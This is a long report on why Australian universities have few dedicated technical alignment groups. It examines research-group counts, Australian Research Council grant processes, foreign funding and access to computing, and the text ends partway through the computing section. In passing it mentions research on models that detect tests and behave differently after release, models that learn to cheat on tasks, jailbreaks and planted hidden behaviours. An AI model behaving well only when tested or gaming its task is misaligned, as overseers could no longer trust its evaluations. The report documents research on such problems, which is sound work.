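# Why Australian universities have few dedicated technical alignment groups

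## What counts as a technical alignment group, and how many Australia has

Technical alignment research is mathematical or experimental work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI companies do much of this work, while universities contribute theory, experiments and trained people. Australian universities do substantial AI research and run large programmes on AI ethics and responsible use, but very few have a standing group whose main work is alignment. The possible explanations are the way Australia funds research, the cost of computing, the difficulty of getting access to the internals of the most capable models, the departure of group leaders and graduates, and the appeal of the ethics programmes. The size of the gap to be explained depends heavily on what counts as a technical alignment group.

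### What the work is

The Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Two of the projects it funds illustrate the work better than this definition.

One is an experiment on existing models. In February, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced the award to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, who study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Developers decide whether to release a model partly by how it behaves in tests. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

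The other is closer to mathematics. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters little by little during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will settle on. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale, then examine whether its predictability lets them steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

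Robustness research is a related field concerned with whether a system holds up under attack or on unfamiliar input. At Monash University, Hao Yang and colleagues have red-teamed language models that accept audio, deliberately attacking them to find where they fail. Alignment researchers also study what a model does when nobody is attacking it. AI ethics and responsible AI cover fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI systems, and governance covers the laws, standards and institutions around them. "AI safety" is the wider term for preventing serious harm from AI and includes alignment, robustness, testing and governance.

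Technical alignment overlaps with neighbouring fields such as robustness. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, leaves out policy, standards and misuse but includes red-teaming and the removal of dangerous knowledge from models, some of which a strict reader would call robustness. A researcher may also write an alignment paper one year and a robustness paper the next, so a count of groups has to be based on each group's main subject rather than on the paper closest to alignment.

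### What a university group consists of

A research group forms around a chief investigator, the academic who leads the grant and usually supervises the students on it. The other members are PhD students, who stay for three or four years, and postdocs, who have a doctorate and work on fixed-term contracts. Grants pay most of the postdocs' salaries and often pay for computing. When the chief investigator leaves or the grants run out, the students finish their degrees, the postdocs find other jobs, and the group ends, even if the university's strategy document promises otherwise.

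The Australian Research Council (ARC) is Australia's main public source of this money outside medicine. Its standard grant for a small team is the Discovery Project. Monash won 78 of these across all subjects in the 2026 round, worth nearly A$62.8 million in total, or about A$800,000 each on average, according to Monash University's *Monash’s Faculty of IT receives $2M+ in 2026 round*.

Tübingen has an example of a dedicated alignment group, with a named leader, alignment in its title, and funding that lasts beyond a single paper. ELLIS Institute's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes a group led by Andriushchenko that works on technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose models, with a particular interest in aligning autonomous agents built on language models. The award for the test-awareness project, which he shares with two other principal investigators, supports five full-time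 researchers for two years.

### Two counts

Under a strict definition, an Australian group counts if alignment is its main stated subject and it has funding for several years and at least three researchers. A loose definition includes any recent project on alignment, or on the safety or robustness of language models, even if only one person is working on it.

The Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), at Adelaide, is one of the country's big AI institutes. Its *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact* counts 302 academic publications in 2024 alone. That year also brought more than A$40 million for new programmes and centres: one for industrial AI, one with the Commonwealth Bank for "foundational" AI, and a Responsible AI Research Centre. None of them has "alignment" in its title. The closest work by one of the institute's fellows is Ehsan Abbasnejad's research on responsible machine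 learning and on how models handle data unlike their training data, which is robustness research and only partly about language.

The University of New South Wales's *Affiliate groups* listed nearly fifty groups connected with its AI Institute in January 2026, on subjects ranging from solar cells to harmful algae. The closest to alignment, judging by their names, are a Trusted Autonomy Group in Canberra and Toby Walsh's Algorithmic Decision Theory group. The AI institute at the University of Technology Sydney had eight labs in 2025 and two groups that cut across them, one on large language models and one on responsible AI. Its seminar series included a talk on aligning language agents with human moral norms.

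A group's title is decent evidence for the strict test, which concerns what the group says its subject is. It is a less reliable guide to the group's actual work, since a lab whose name doesn't mention alignment could still work on it full time.

Besides the Monash work, there are smaller projects at other universities. Zhuang Li, a lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, lists language-model safety among the topics of six conference papers from 2025 in *Welcome to Zhuang Li’s Personal Website*. Macquarie's SocialNLP Lab lists two internal grants for language-model safety, one related to health misinformation, in *Research Grants & Funding*. At Deakin, Mahmoud describes a doctorate in trustworthy AI and work on the robustness and alignment of language models. He appears to be the Omar Mahmoud whose paper in Arb Research's catalogue, from 2025, is about a trade-off between reducing a model's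 false statements and keeping it safe.

The two remaining universities have the strongest claim to a technical alignment group. Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University (ANU), works on the mathematical theory of general agents. Daniel Murfet built a group at the University of Melbourne that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Both have alignment-related papers in the catalogue for 2025, but the strict count depends on whether either university still has a resident leader, students and funding.

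| University | Evidence | Date | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU | Hutter's papers on the theory of agents, listed by Arb Research | 2025 | Open | Yes |
| Melbourne | Murfet's papers on learning dynamics, listed by Arb Research | 2025 | Open | Yes |
| Monash | Safety of audio and multimodal models, from Monash University | 2025–26 | No: one project in a broader group | Yes |
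| RMIT | Language-model safety papers, from Li | May 2025 | No: one topic among several | Yes |
| Macquarie | Grants on language-model safety, from *Research Grants & Funding* | April 2026 | No: main subject is social language processing | Yes |
| Deakin | One researcher's work on model safety, from Mahmoud | 2025 | No: no group of three in evidence | Yes |
| Adelaide | Robustness work at AIML | 2023–25 | None identified | Borderline |
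| UNSW | Affiliate list from UNSW | January 2026 | None identified | None identified |
| UTS | Labs and cross-lab groups at UTS | 2025 | None identified | None identified |

By the strict definition, these nine universities therefore have between zero and two technical alignment groups. By the loose definition, they have six, or seven if Adelaide is included. Both figures are minimums for the country, because Australia has around forty universities and the table leaves out some with large computing schools, including Sydney and Queensland.

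The loose count also slightly overstates the field. Li has written with the Monash researchers, so RMIT and Monash are less separate than their two rows suggest, and a small internal grant at Macquarie counts the same as several years of theory at ANU. The loose entries mainly lack a focus on technical alignment. Macquarie's lab has funding, including a defence research grant of about A$3 million for advanced AI systems and national security, and four people wrote each of the Monash audio papers. These are working groups by any ordinary standard, but they have chosen to focus on other subjects.

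### Checking the counts against outside lists

Arb Research's catalogue for the year to 30 November 2025 has about 800 links, arranged by research agenda. It names no Australian university, though its "funded by" entries include Oxford, Cambridge, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Mila (Montréal's AI institute) listed together with CIFAR (a Canadian research funder). Several people with Australian connections appear without affiliations, including Hutter, Murfet and Mahmoud. Two others are the philosophers David Chalmers, formerly at ANU, who has a paper on interpretability, and Seth Lazar, long at ANU, whose entry concerns whose values AI should serve. Lazar's entry is sociotechnical work, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, and it would not pass the strict test.

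This agrees with the table but doesn't strongly confirm it. Arb Research's team spent about two hours on each entry and warns that an omission is not strong evidence about someone's relevance. The team used language models to filter candidate links before people curated them, and a reader from the company AE Studio found invented paper titles in one entry, since corrected. The search also relied heavily on the phrases "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability" and on two web forums popular with the alignment community. It could easily miss an Australian robustness researcher who publishes at language-processing conferences and never posts on those forums, but it would be much less likely to miss a standing group with alignment in its name, which is the kind of group at issue here.

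Australia ranks seventh in the world by number of AI safety articles, however, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO counts 1,186 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an Australian organisation. These articles averaged 50.9 citations each, the highest among the ten countries with the most articles and ahead of the United States at 48.1.

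Australia has produced more than a thousand safety papers but perhaps has no alignment group. This is mostly because the two counts measure different things. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a "very broad definition" meant to capture anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. A machine-learning model picks out the articles, with some false positives, and ETO treats the totals as estimates. A paper on defending an image classifier could plausibly be counted. ETO also credits a country with any paper that has at least one author there, so a paper led from Beijing with a Sydney co-author adds one to Australia's total. The figure is good evidence that Australians work on safety and security in the broad sense, but it gives almost no indication of how many work on alignment.

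### Whether the scarcity is peculiar to Australia

Australia publishes AI research at about the same rate as similar countries, so low output does not explain why it has few dedicated technical alignment groups. *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (Australian Academy of Science, 2025) cites OECD publication rates that are almost level for Australia, Canada and the UK. Australia is ahead of the other two on ETO's safety counts per person, based on populations of roughly 27, 41 and 69 million respectively.

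| | Australia | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications per million people, 2024 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 1,186 | 1,486 | 2,471 |
| AI safety articles per million people, 2019–2024 | 44 | 36 | 36 |
| Growth in AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 177% | 137% | 119% |
| Citations per AI safety article | 50.9 | 39.8 | 37.8 |

So a general shortage of AI research cannot account for a gap with Canada or the UK, and neither can a shortage of safety papers in ETO's sense. (All three look modest beside Singapore and Hong Kong, which each passed 250 AI publications per million people in 2024.)

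Canada appears to have more technical alignment groups than Australia. In February, Amii (2026), the Alberta machine-learning institute, reported that four Canadian researchers had won funding in the Alignment Project's first round. Two of them are at Amii. Linglong Kong will test a statistical method for correcting a model that has learned to cheat on its task, and Bei Jiang will estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary testing to catch. CIFAR also describes a project by Yonatan Kahn at Toronto, who will use simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn and generalise. Arb Research's catalogue lists two more researchers, Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger, both of the Université de Montréal.

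But these are award-holders and names, and many of them would fail the strict test. Kong and Jiang each receive $165,000 for one year, with an option on a second. That funds a project, and on that evidence alone each would pass only the loose test, as Monash does. The same problem comes up in the UK. OxRML, a lab apparently at Oxford, focuses on evaluating language models, AI safety, interpretability and how people interact with models. It easily passes the loose test, but whether alignment is its main subject is arguable. Oxford also has Yarin Gal and Alessandro Abate, who are both in the catalogue but whose research programmes extend well beyond alignment. It seems likely that the UK and Canada each have more dedicated groups than Australia, but a firm count for either would require the same lab-by-lab sorting and would probably be in single digits.

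With numbers that small, chance matters. If all four Canadian award-holders led dedicated groups, which is a generous assumption, and Canada had no others, the expected number for Australia would be 2.6, given that it has about two-thirds of Canada's population and assuming that groups form independently at the same rate per head in both countries. Australia would still have none about 7% of the time, and one or none about 26% of the time. A difference of four to zero is therefore suggestive, and four to one is barely suggestive. A single researcher's move can also change the totals. Krueger ran his group at Cambridge before he went to Montréal, so his move lowered the British count by one and raised the Canadian count by one.

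Alignment researchers are also scarce nearly everywhere. Arb Research estimates that Murfet's area has 10 to 50 full-time people worldwide, and that the formal study of whether AI systems will accept correction, where it lists one of Hutter's papers, has 1 to 10. A three-person group in Canberra or Melbourne would be a noticeable share of either. UK AISI reports that the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its 60 grants went to eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Most countries with applicants therefore received no grants, although one funder's choices are only a partial guide to where alignment researchers work.

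The comparison with Canada and the UK therefore supports only limited conclusions. It rules out a shortage of AI researchers in Australia, but suggests that the country probably has a few groups fewer than expected. That shortfall is large relative to Australia's total of between zero and two, and each missing group would have depended on a particular person getting a grant, finding computing resources and deciding to stay.

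## How research grants are awarded, and what they pay for

An Australian academic who wants to start an alignment group will probably have to ask the Australian Research Council (ARC) for the money. The ARC spends about A$1.03 billion a year, according to its *Policy Review of the National Competitive Grants Program* (2025). That is 7% of the government's spending on research and development, but about 40% of its competitive research grants. The ARC's grants programme is the only one outside medicine that commits most of its money to early-stage research, and nearly all university work on alignment is early-stage. So if ARC assessors dislike the subject, or if ARC grants are the wrong size for it, that could explain much of the shortage of alignment groups.

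### How a proposal moves through the ARC

The grant rules do not exclude alignment research. The Australian Research Council's (2024) guidelines for Discovery Projects cover pure basic, strategic basic and applied research in every discipline except medicine, so a theory of how agents behave and an experiment on why a language model misleads its users are both eligible. The ARC does not fund "experimental development", roughly the work of turning results into products.

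For the 2025, 2026 and 2027 rounds, applicants began with an expression of interest, a two-page pitch with no budget. Three members of the ARC's College of Experts, a standing body of academics from all fields, scored each pitch independently. The ARC invited the applicants with the best pitches to write a full application, which specialist reviewers assessed in more detail. A selection committee ranked the full applications, and the ARC's Board made the final decision. The minister no longer approves individual Discovery Projects, but can direct the Board to refuse one for reasons of security, defence or international relations.

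The process takes about a year. The 2026 round opened on 31 October 2024, and the ARC announced most of the results on 28 October 2025. This delay is a bigger problem for experiments on AI models than for mathematics, because an applicant who proposed experiments on the best models of late 2024 would have started work in 2026, on different models.

All applicants face poor odds. In the 2026 round, the Australian Research Council (ARC) funded 538 projects from 4,063 expressions of interest, or about 13%, according to its *Review of the Discovery Projects 2-step application process*. Two years earlier, when every applicant had to write a full proposal, it funded 421 out of 2,590, or 16.3%. The success rate fell even though the ARC funded more projects, because a two-page expression of interest is quick to write and many more people submitted one.

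The same review notes that College members were the only assessors at the first stage, so proposals in "highly specialised or emerging sub-fields" may not have reached anyone who knew the subject well. For an alignment proposal, an assessor who works on databases or bridge design might have only two pages from which to learn what test awareness is, why it matters and whether the applicant's method could detect it. The review also found that some strong projects scored badly as pitches but better as full applications. It doesn't break the results down by sub-field, so harm to alignment proposals is plausible but unmeasured.

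Seniority probably matters more. In the 2026 round, applications led by someone within five years of a doctorate succeeded 5.4% of the time (about 11 of 204), compared with 14.9% for those led by someone at least sixteen years past it. The ARC says this is because Discovery Projects are meant for established investigators, and it has separate fellowships for junior ones. Teams with a College member succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 12.1% for teams without one. The ARC attributes this gap to the members' eminence and notes that it predates the two-page pitch. A young field with two or three senior people in the country will have few of the applicants most likely to win.

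Discovery Projects then sorts applicants by discipline into five broad panels, and most alignment proposals would go to engineering, information and computing sciences. That panel received 1,120 expressions of interest in the 2026 round and funded 12.2% of them, a little below the average. A proposal on learning theory could go instead to the panel for mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences, which funded 14.4%. The difference is too small to make the choice of panel important.

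National priorities do little to exclude alignment either. They are broad, and most ARC-funded research already falls within one of them. Of the 18 teams that wrote full applications for the latest Centres of Excellence, 14 claimed to address the priority "building a secure and resilient nation", including six of the eight winners. An alignment team could plausibly have made the same claim.

### AI research has had grants, while quantum physics has had centres

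The Australian Academy of Science adds up ARC funding for research classified as AI and gets A$240 million from 2010 to 2023, or about A$17 million a year. Quantum physics received A$226 million over the same period. The totals are close, but the ARC paid them out in very different ways. AI researchers mostly got individual grants, whereas quantum physicists had a succession of Centres of Excellence. (The AI total leaves out the A$33.4 million Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society.)

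The Academy describes the AI funding as "ad hoc and atomised", which matters when a project ends and its postdoc needs another job. In a Centre of Excellence, which can run for seven years, a student can finish a doctorate and move to a postdoc in a neighbouring team, and the work can continue if one leader leaves. Successive centres extend this continuity over decades. That continuity allowed Australian quantum physics to grow from a few laboratories into a field with its own career path. Going by the Academy's figures, AI probably had enough money to do something similar but never had it in one place.

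Success rates do not show that the ARC is biased against AI. The Academy reports a 16% success rate in 2024 for projects classified mainly as AI or machine learning, and treats it as low. It is low, but the rates that year were similar for all Discovery Projects (16.3%) and for the engineering and computing panel (16.2%). The comparison is rough because the Academy's figure may include other ARC schemes.

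### The 2026 round of Centres of Excellence

An Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence can receive between A$1 million and A$5 million a year. The ARC rarely selects new centres, and the round before 2026 was in 2023. Competition in the 2026 round was steep, according to the ARC's report. Unlike Discovery Projects, centres still need the minister's approval.

| Panel | Expressions of interest | Full applications | Centres |
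|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences and biotechnology | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineering, information and computing | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Humanities, arts and social sciences | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 18 | 8 |

The eight centres share A$279.8 million, and nearly all received exactly A$35 million. They study oceans, prisoner reintegration, the mathematics of security in the quantum era, quantum computer performance, work in a digital age, peptides and proteins, human origins, and renewable fuels. None is about AI or AI safety, though AI will presumably come up in the centre on digital work, which Sharon Parker leads at Curtin University.

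Only one of the 18 full applications gave information and computing sciences as its main field, and it won. The partner contributions in the ARC's figures show that it is Nalini Joshi's centre at Sydney, on mathematics for "quantum era security and trust". The country's new computing centre is therefore largely a quantum one. It and Andrea Morello's centre at the University of New South Wales together bring A$70 million to quantum subjects in a single round, almost a third of the total the Academy counted for quantum physics in the previous fourteen years.

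Engineering and computing won one centre from 21 bids, and biology won none. The engineering and computing success rate was about 5%, roughly half the overall rate of 9%. But at the overall rate, 21 bids would be expected to produce only about two winners, so getting one is very little evidence of neglect.

The size of team that a bid requires better explains why there is no alignment centre. The 18 full applications named 395 directors and chief investigators, about 22 each. The eight winning teams had 243 partner organisations, about 30 per centre, which pledged A$128.9 million in cash and in kind. After the first cut, the quality of the research programme counts for only 20% of the score. The investigators' record, the governance, the training environment and the links with users of the research count for 20% each. Australia has at most two dedicated alignment groups, so a bid could not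 name 22 alignment researchers or show how they would be governed.

ETO's broad count includes enough Australian authors for a bid to set up a centre for AI safety in the wider sense. It could have included an alignment programme with three or four investigators, supported by the rest of the centre. One of the 67 teams rejected at the first stage may have proposed this, but the ARC does not publish the titles of rejected expressions of interest.

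### What A$725,800 buys

The Discovery Project closest to alignment is at the University of Sydney, which the earlier count of nine universities left out. Tongliang Liu leads the project, which is about jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to produce harmful answers it has been trained to refuse. According to CivicGraph's *Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2026), which reproduces the ARC's record, the team plans a theoretical analysis of why models are vulnerable, a "universal" attack that would expose many kinds of weakness, and a defence against them. Most of this is robustness research, although the team also says in the summary that the work will help AI "align with human values". That aim is enough to add Sydney to the loose list, bringing the count to seven, or eight with Adelaide.

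The Sydney grant is worth up to A$725,800 and ends in March 2029, so it probably runs for three years. That is typical of a Discovery Project. In the 2026 round, over 520 projects were awarded more than A$370 million, according to the Australian Research Council's *Over $370 million invested in fundamental research to advance Australia’s knowledge*, which comes to roughly A$700,000 each. The scheme's maximum is much higher, but few projects get close to it. Funding Centre's *Discovery Projects Grants 2027* gives a range of A$30,000 to A$500,000, which must be per year, since the Sydney total exceeds it.

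To see what sort of group this pays for, assume a postdoc costs A$140,000 a year, including superannuation and other employment costs, and a PhD stipend is A$38,000. These are round assumptions, not figures from Liu's budget. The university normally pays the chief investigator's salary.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| One postdoc | A$420,000 |
| Two PhD students | A$228,000 |
| Computing, travel, equipment and everything else | A$77,800 |
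| Total | A$725,800 |

The grant would not cover a second postdoc. If the first one cost 10% more than assumed, the money left over would fall by more than half, to about A$36,000. Since a PhD usually takes longer than three years, the university or another grant would have to pay for the students' last months.

Even so, with the chief investigator this group has four people and three years of funding, which meets the strict test for size and duration. One average grant to someone whose main subject was alignment would therefore create a dedicated group. Australia seems to be only a few groups short of the number expected for its size, and four Discovery Projects would be less than 1% of those the ARC funded in the 2026 round. So the total amount of ARC money can't be the obstacle.

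Keeping such a group going is harder than starting it. Suppose the leader applies for a successor grant once a year for three years, with a 12.2% chance each time. The chance of at least one success is about 32%. If the team includes a College member, the chance is 27% each time and about 61% over the three years. These estimates treat each attempt as independent, so they are too high for a weak proposal and too low for a strong one that improves after each rejection. Still, with odds like these, a group that depends on one grant at a time usually doesn't last long, and a sensible leader also applies for money in health, defence or cybersecurity. After a few years of that, alignment may no longer be the group's main subject.

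A centre funded at A$35 million over seven years receives as much as about 48 grants of the Sydney size. At A$5 million a year, it could support around twenty such groups at once, before administrative costs, and they would not need to reapply every three years. The ARC's Research Hubs and Training Centres fall between the two in size. In October the ARC awarded A$82.5 million to 17 of them, an average of about A$4.9 million each (Australian Research Council, *$82.5 million awarded for 17 new Research Hubs and Training Centres*). That amount would suit alignment research, but the programme is meant to transform industries, and Australia has no frontier AI company to act as the obvious partner.

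### Whether the ARC disfavours alignment

Other alignment projects are hard to find in the ARC's announcements. The highlights of the 2026 Discovery round include kelp restoration, an anti-fertility vaccine for rabbits and a study of workplace fatigue in the age of AI. None concerns AI safety. Monash's Faculty of Information Technology won three projects in that round. The closest to alignment received A$797,397 for "responsible" avatar agents, and combines generating lifelike avatars with detecting deepfakes. Monash describes the deepfake detection as the project's safety component. This work is useful, but it has little to do with whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

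A press release mentions perhaps a dozen projects out of more than 500, so the absence of alignment projects from it is weak evidence that none were funded. Searching by research classification is not much better, because there is no code for alignment. The Academy's A$240 million figure counts grants under AI and machine-learning codes, so it would not include a grant like Liu's, which is filed under data management and data science. An alignment theorist's grant could be filed under statistics or pure mathematics.

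A list of funded grants cannot show why a subject is missing. Assessors may be rejecting alignment proposals, or hardly anyone may be submitting them. Only the rejected proposals could show which explanation is right.

It would take roughly two dozen straight rejections to suggest, by the usual 5% standard, that assessors were treating alignment proposals worse than others. If five people had proposed alignment projects to the engineering and computing panel in the 2026 round, and the assessors had treated them like everyone else, there would still have been a 52% chance that all five failed. With twenty proposals, the chance falls to 7%. Australia probably doesn't have enough alignment researchers to write two dozen proposals in one year, so even a complete record of rejections might have to cover several rounds to show whether assessors treated them differently.

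The limited evidence points weakly towards low demand. AI projects as a whole succeed at the normal rate, and the Sydney assessors were evidently not put off by a summary that mentioned human values and harmful responses. The ARC also funds work on unusual questions about AI risk. Its public database, which it says holds 34,963 grants, includes a 2026 Future Fellowship of A$1.15 million for Victoria Lorrimar at the University of Notre Dame Australia, who will study how Australians use AI for spiritual guidance and what risks that carries. Future Fellowships support mid-career researchers for about four years, and an alignment researcher with a good record could apply for one.

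Generalist assessors and the low success rate of junior applicants could reduce the number of alignment proposals as well as their chance of being funded. A researcher who expects a College member to find alignment odd, or who has no long record in it, may write a proposal about cybersecurity instead. The choice of topic would then look like the applicant's own preference, when it was partly a guess about the assessors. This seems likely to happen sometimes, but how often is unknown.

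The Australian Research Council (ARC) is about to change its grant schemes. Its *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026), published in July, recommends a simpler structure built around "funding the best early-stage research". The most relevant new scheme is Explore, for high-risk, high-reward research. Explore is to receive 5% of the money each year, according to Future Campus' *ARC Grant Reforms Finally Unveiled*. That would be around A$50 million if the ARC's budget stays near A$1 billion. In the discussion paper that preceded the report, the ARC said it should take more risk on early-career researchers and on "unproven" ideas, and an alignment researcher five years out of a doctorate is a fair example of both.

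Breakthrough, the scheme that will replace most individual project grants, is to get 40%. Another, Prioritise, will get 8% every second year for major programmes on national issues. A whole-of-government process will propose its topics and the minister will approve them, so an alignment programme would need political support before any researcher could apply. According to the Australian Research Council's *Revitalised NCGP*, Explore will open in March 2027, Breakthrough in late 2028 and full applications for Prioritise in 2029. The council's *Release of the National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* confirms that the old schemes will continue until then, with at least one more round of Discovery Projects. These changes can't explain the present shortage, but they mean that a researcher who wants a large ARC grant for alignment has a long wait.

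### Money from outside the ARC

The Department of Defence already funds some of this work, including A$800,000 for a Monash project called Trustworthy Generative AI: Towards Safe and Aligned Foundation Models. Dinh Phung leads the project with a team from the Faculty of Information Technology. Its four streams cover certification, alignment, multimodality and personalisation, according to the website of the chief investigator who runs the personalisation stream (tuananhbui89, 2025).

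This is the clearest case of an Australian grant with alignment in its title, and it is slightly larger than Liu's. But alignment is only one of its four streams. If they share the money equally, alignment gets A$200,000, enough to employ one postdoc for about seventeen months. Monash therefore has more alignment funding than its published papers on audio models indicate, but on this evidence it still has no dedicated group. Defence also funds the larger project at Macquarie. It has a real interest in AI that behaves predictably, so it may continue to be a useful funder, though it will want research that serves defence.

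Australian universities have also received philanthropic grants, such as the one to the MINT Lab at ANU, but there is little philanthropic money for technical alignment anywhere. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, supported about US$12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) A single Australian Centre of Excellence, at A$5 million a year, would spend more than a quarter of that amount. Australian applicants compete for Open Philanthropy's money with applicants from around the world.

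The UK-led Alignment Project looks like the best fit. It awarded £27 million to its first 60 projects, an average of £450,000, or about A$900,000. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment researchers, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. At the upper end, the grants pay for a substantial team. The Tübingen award pays for more people than the Sydney grant could employ.

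The fund's grants are also harder to win than Discovery Project grants. It received over 800 applications, invited 101 teams to submit full proposals, and funded at most 7.5% of applicants. But alignment specialists did not have to explain what alignment was to the expert reviewers, and UK AISI staff worked with the shortlisted teams on their plans and budgets before the review.

The public announcements do not show whether any Australian university received a grant. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says only that the projects are in eight countries. UK AISI describes three of the 60: Scientist AI at the non-profit LawZero, a project by economists at Yale and MIT, and the Stanford work on optimisers. The ELLIS Institute announced one more and CIFAR four. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*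 adds a project led by Ben Van Roy to model mathematically how training produces a misaligned system, and a study led by John Duchi of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. None of these ten projects is led from an Australian university. The other fifty could include one or two that are. An Australian university's press office would surely have mentioned a grant, but this is a presumption, as the full list has not been checked.

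Australian researchers knew about the fund. In November 2025, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney's mathematical research institute. One session was a discussion with Edmund Lau of the UK institute, who helped lead the fund's call for research in learning theory, according to the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. Learning theory is Murfet's own area, and the fund suited this group very well.

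Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced only in November 2025, joined the coalition in February 2026, on the day the UK announced the first-round winners. This was too late to encourage Australians to apply for that round. The new partners and additional funding brought in £12 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million. The remaining £6.4 million includes Australia's share, along with those of Microsoft and others.

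There may not be another chance to apply soon. In February the UK government said that a second round would open in the summer, but according to the fund's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The UK institute does expect to run other academic grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and was open to universities outside the UK. On the assumptions used for Sydney, £200,000 would pay for a postdoc for nearly three years, but not for the students.

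Canada joined the same coalition by a different route, with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, which runs the institute's research programme, as partners from the launch in July 2025. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR then committed C$1 million to four projects at Canadian universities. Each project gets C$165,000 a year, plus computing and expert support. Three of the four leaders hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, long-term research posts under the national AI strategy. One of them, Zhijing Jin at Toronto, will use game theory to look for guarantees that hold when several AI agents work together.

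The Canadian grants are modest: Liu's grant in Sydney is worth more than any of them, at about A$242,000 a year, and lasts longer. But Canada has an organisation that looks specifically for domestic safety research, with sixteen projects in its programme so far. It funds people who already have secure posts, so a one-year grant can add alignment work to a group that doesn't need the grant to survive. An Australian with the same idea would compete with more than a thousand engineering and computing proposals at the ARC. If the idea lost, the money would go to another good project, most likely on a different subject, whereas CIFAR gives the money from a rejected safety proposal to another safety researcher.

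## Access to compute and to frontier models

After salaries and stipends, a grant the size of Sydney's leaves about A$77,800 for computing and everything else. If alignment experiments cost much more than that, and Australian researchers can't use someone else's computers, some will have chosen other subjects. How much computing a researcher needs depends almost entirely on the kind of alignment research they do.

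### What the different kinds of work need

Theoretical work needs almost no compute, so a lack of it would be a poor explanation for whatever happened to the theorists at ANU and Melbourne.

Researchers can experiment on a company's model through a paid interface without much hardware of their own. They send prompts to the model, which runs on the company's hardware, and pay for the text that goes in and comes out. They can use this method to study whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. But they see only the model's answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model halfway through the study.

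In white-box work, researchers usually download an open-weight model and run it on processors they control, so that they can read or alter its internal activations. Another common design is to train a hidden unwanted behaviour into the model and check whether a detection method finds it. The most expensive work is training models at or near the frontier, for example to learn how a new training method affects the goals of a very capable model.

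Whether a white-box experiment is possible usually depends on memory, because the model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it needs two of the common 80 GB GPUs. Training it takes far more memory. For every parameter, an ordinary training program stores the parameter itself (2 bytes), a more precise copy (4), a gradient that gives the direction of the next adjustment (2), and two running averages that smooth the adjustments (4 each). The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 TB for this model, which would fill fourteen 80 GB GPUs. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so a real job would probably use sixteen or more GPUs.

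| Task | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a compressed version | 0.5 | 35 GB | 500 GB |
| Run the model | 2 | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| Train every parameter | 16 | 1.12 TB | 16 TB |

Researchers often avoid the bottom row by freezing the model and training a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running it. The right-hand column is harder to avoid, because the leading open-weight models are much bigger than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion.

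Processing time is less of a problem. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Suppose a researcher runs a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each to compare its activations on test questions and on real requests. That takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Nvidia's V100 GPU, introduced in 2017, can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, the experiment needs only about 31 GPU-hours.

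### What an Australian academic can use

Australia has two national supercomputing centres for researchers, the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) in Canberra and Pawsey in Perth. NCI's machine, Gadi, has 776 GPUs, according to ANU, which hosts it. Most are old. UNSW's *GADI & Pawsey* lists 640 V100s and 16 A100s, the V100's successor. That leaves 120, the same number of "next-generation" GPUs that NCI's director, Andrew Rohl, reported to a parliamentary committee in October, according to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026).

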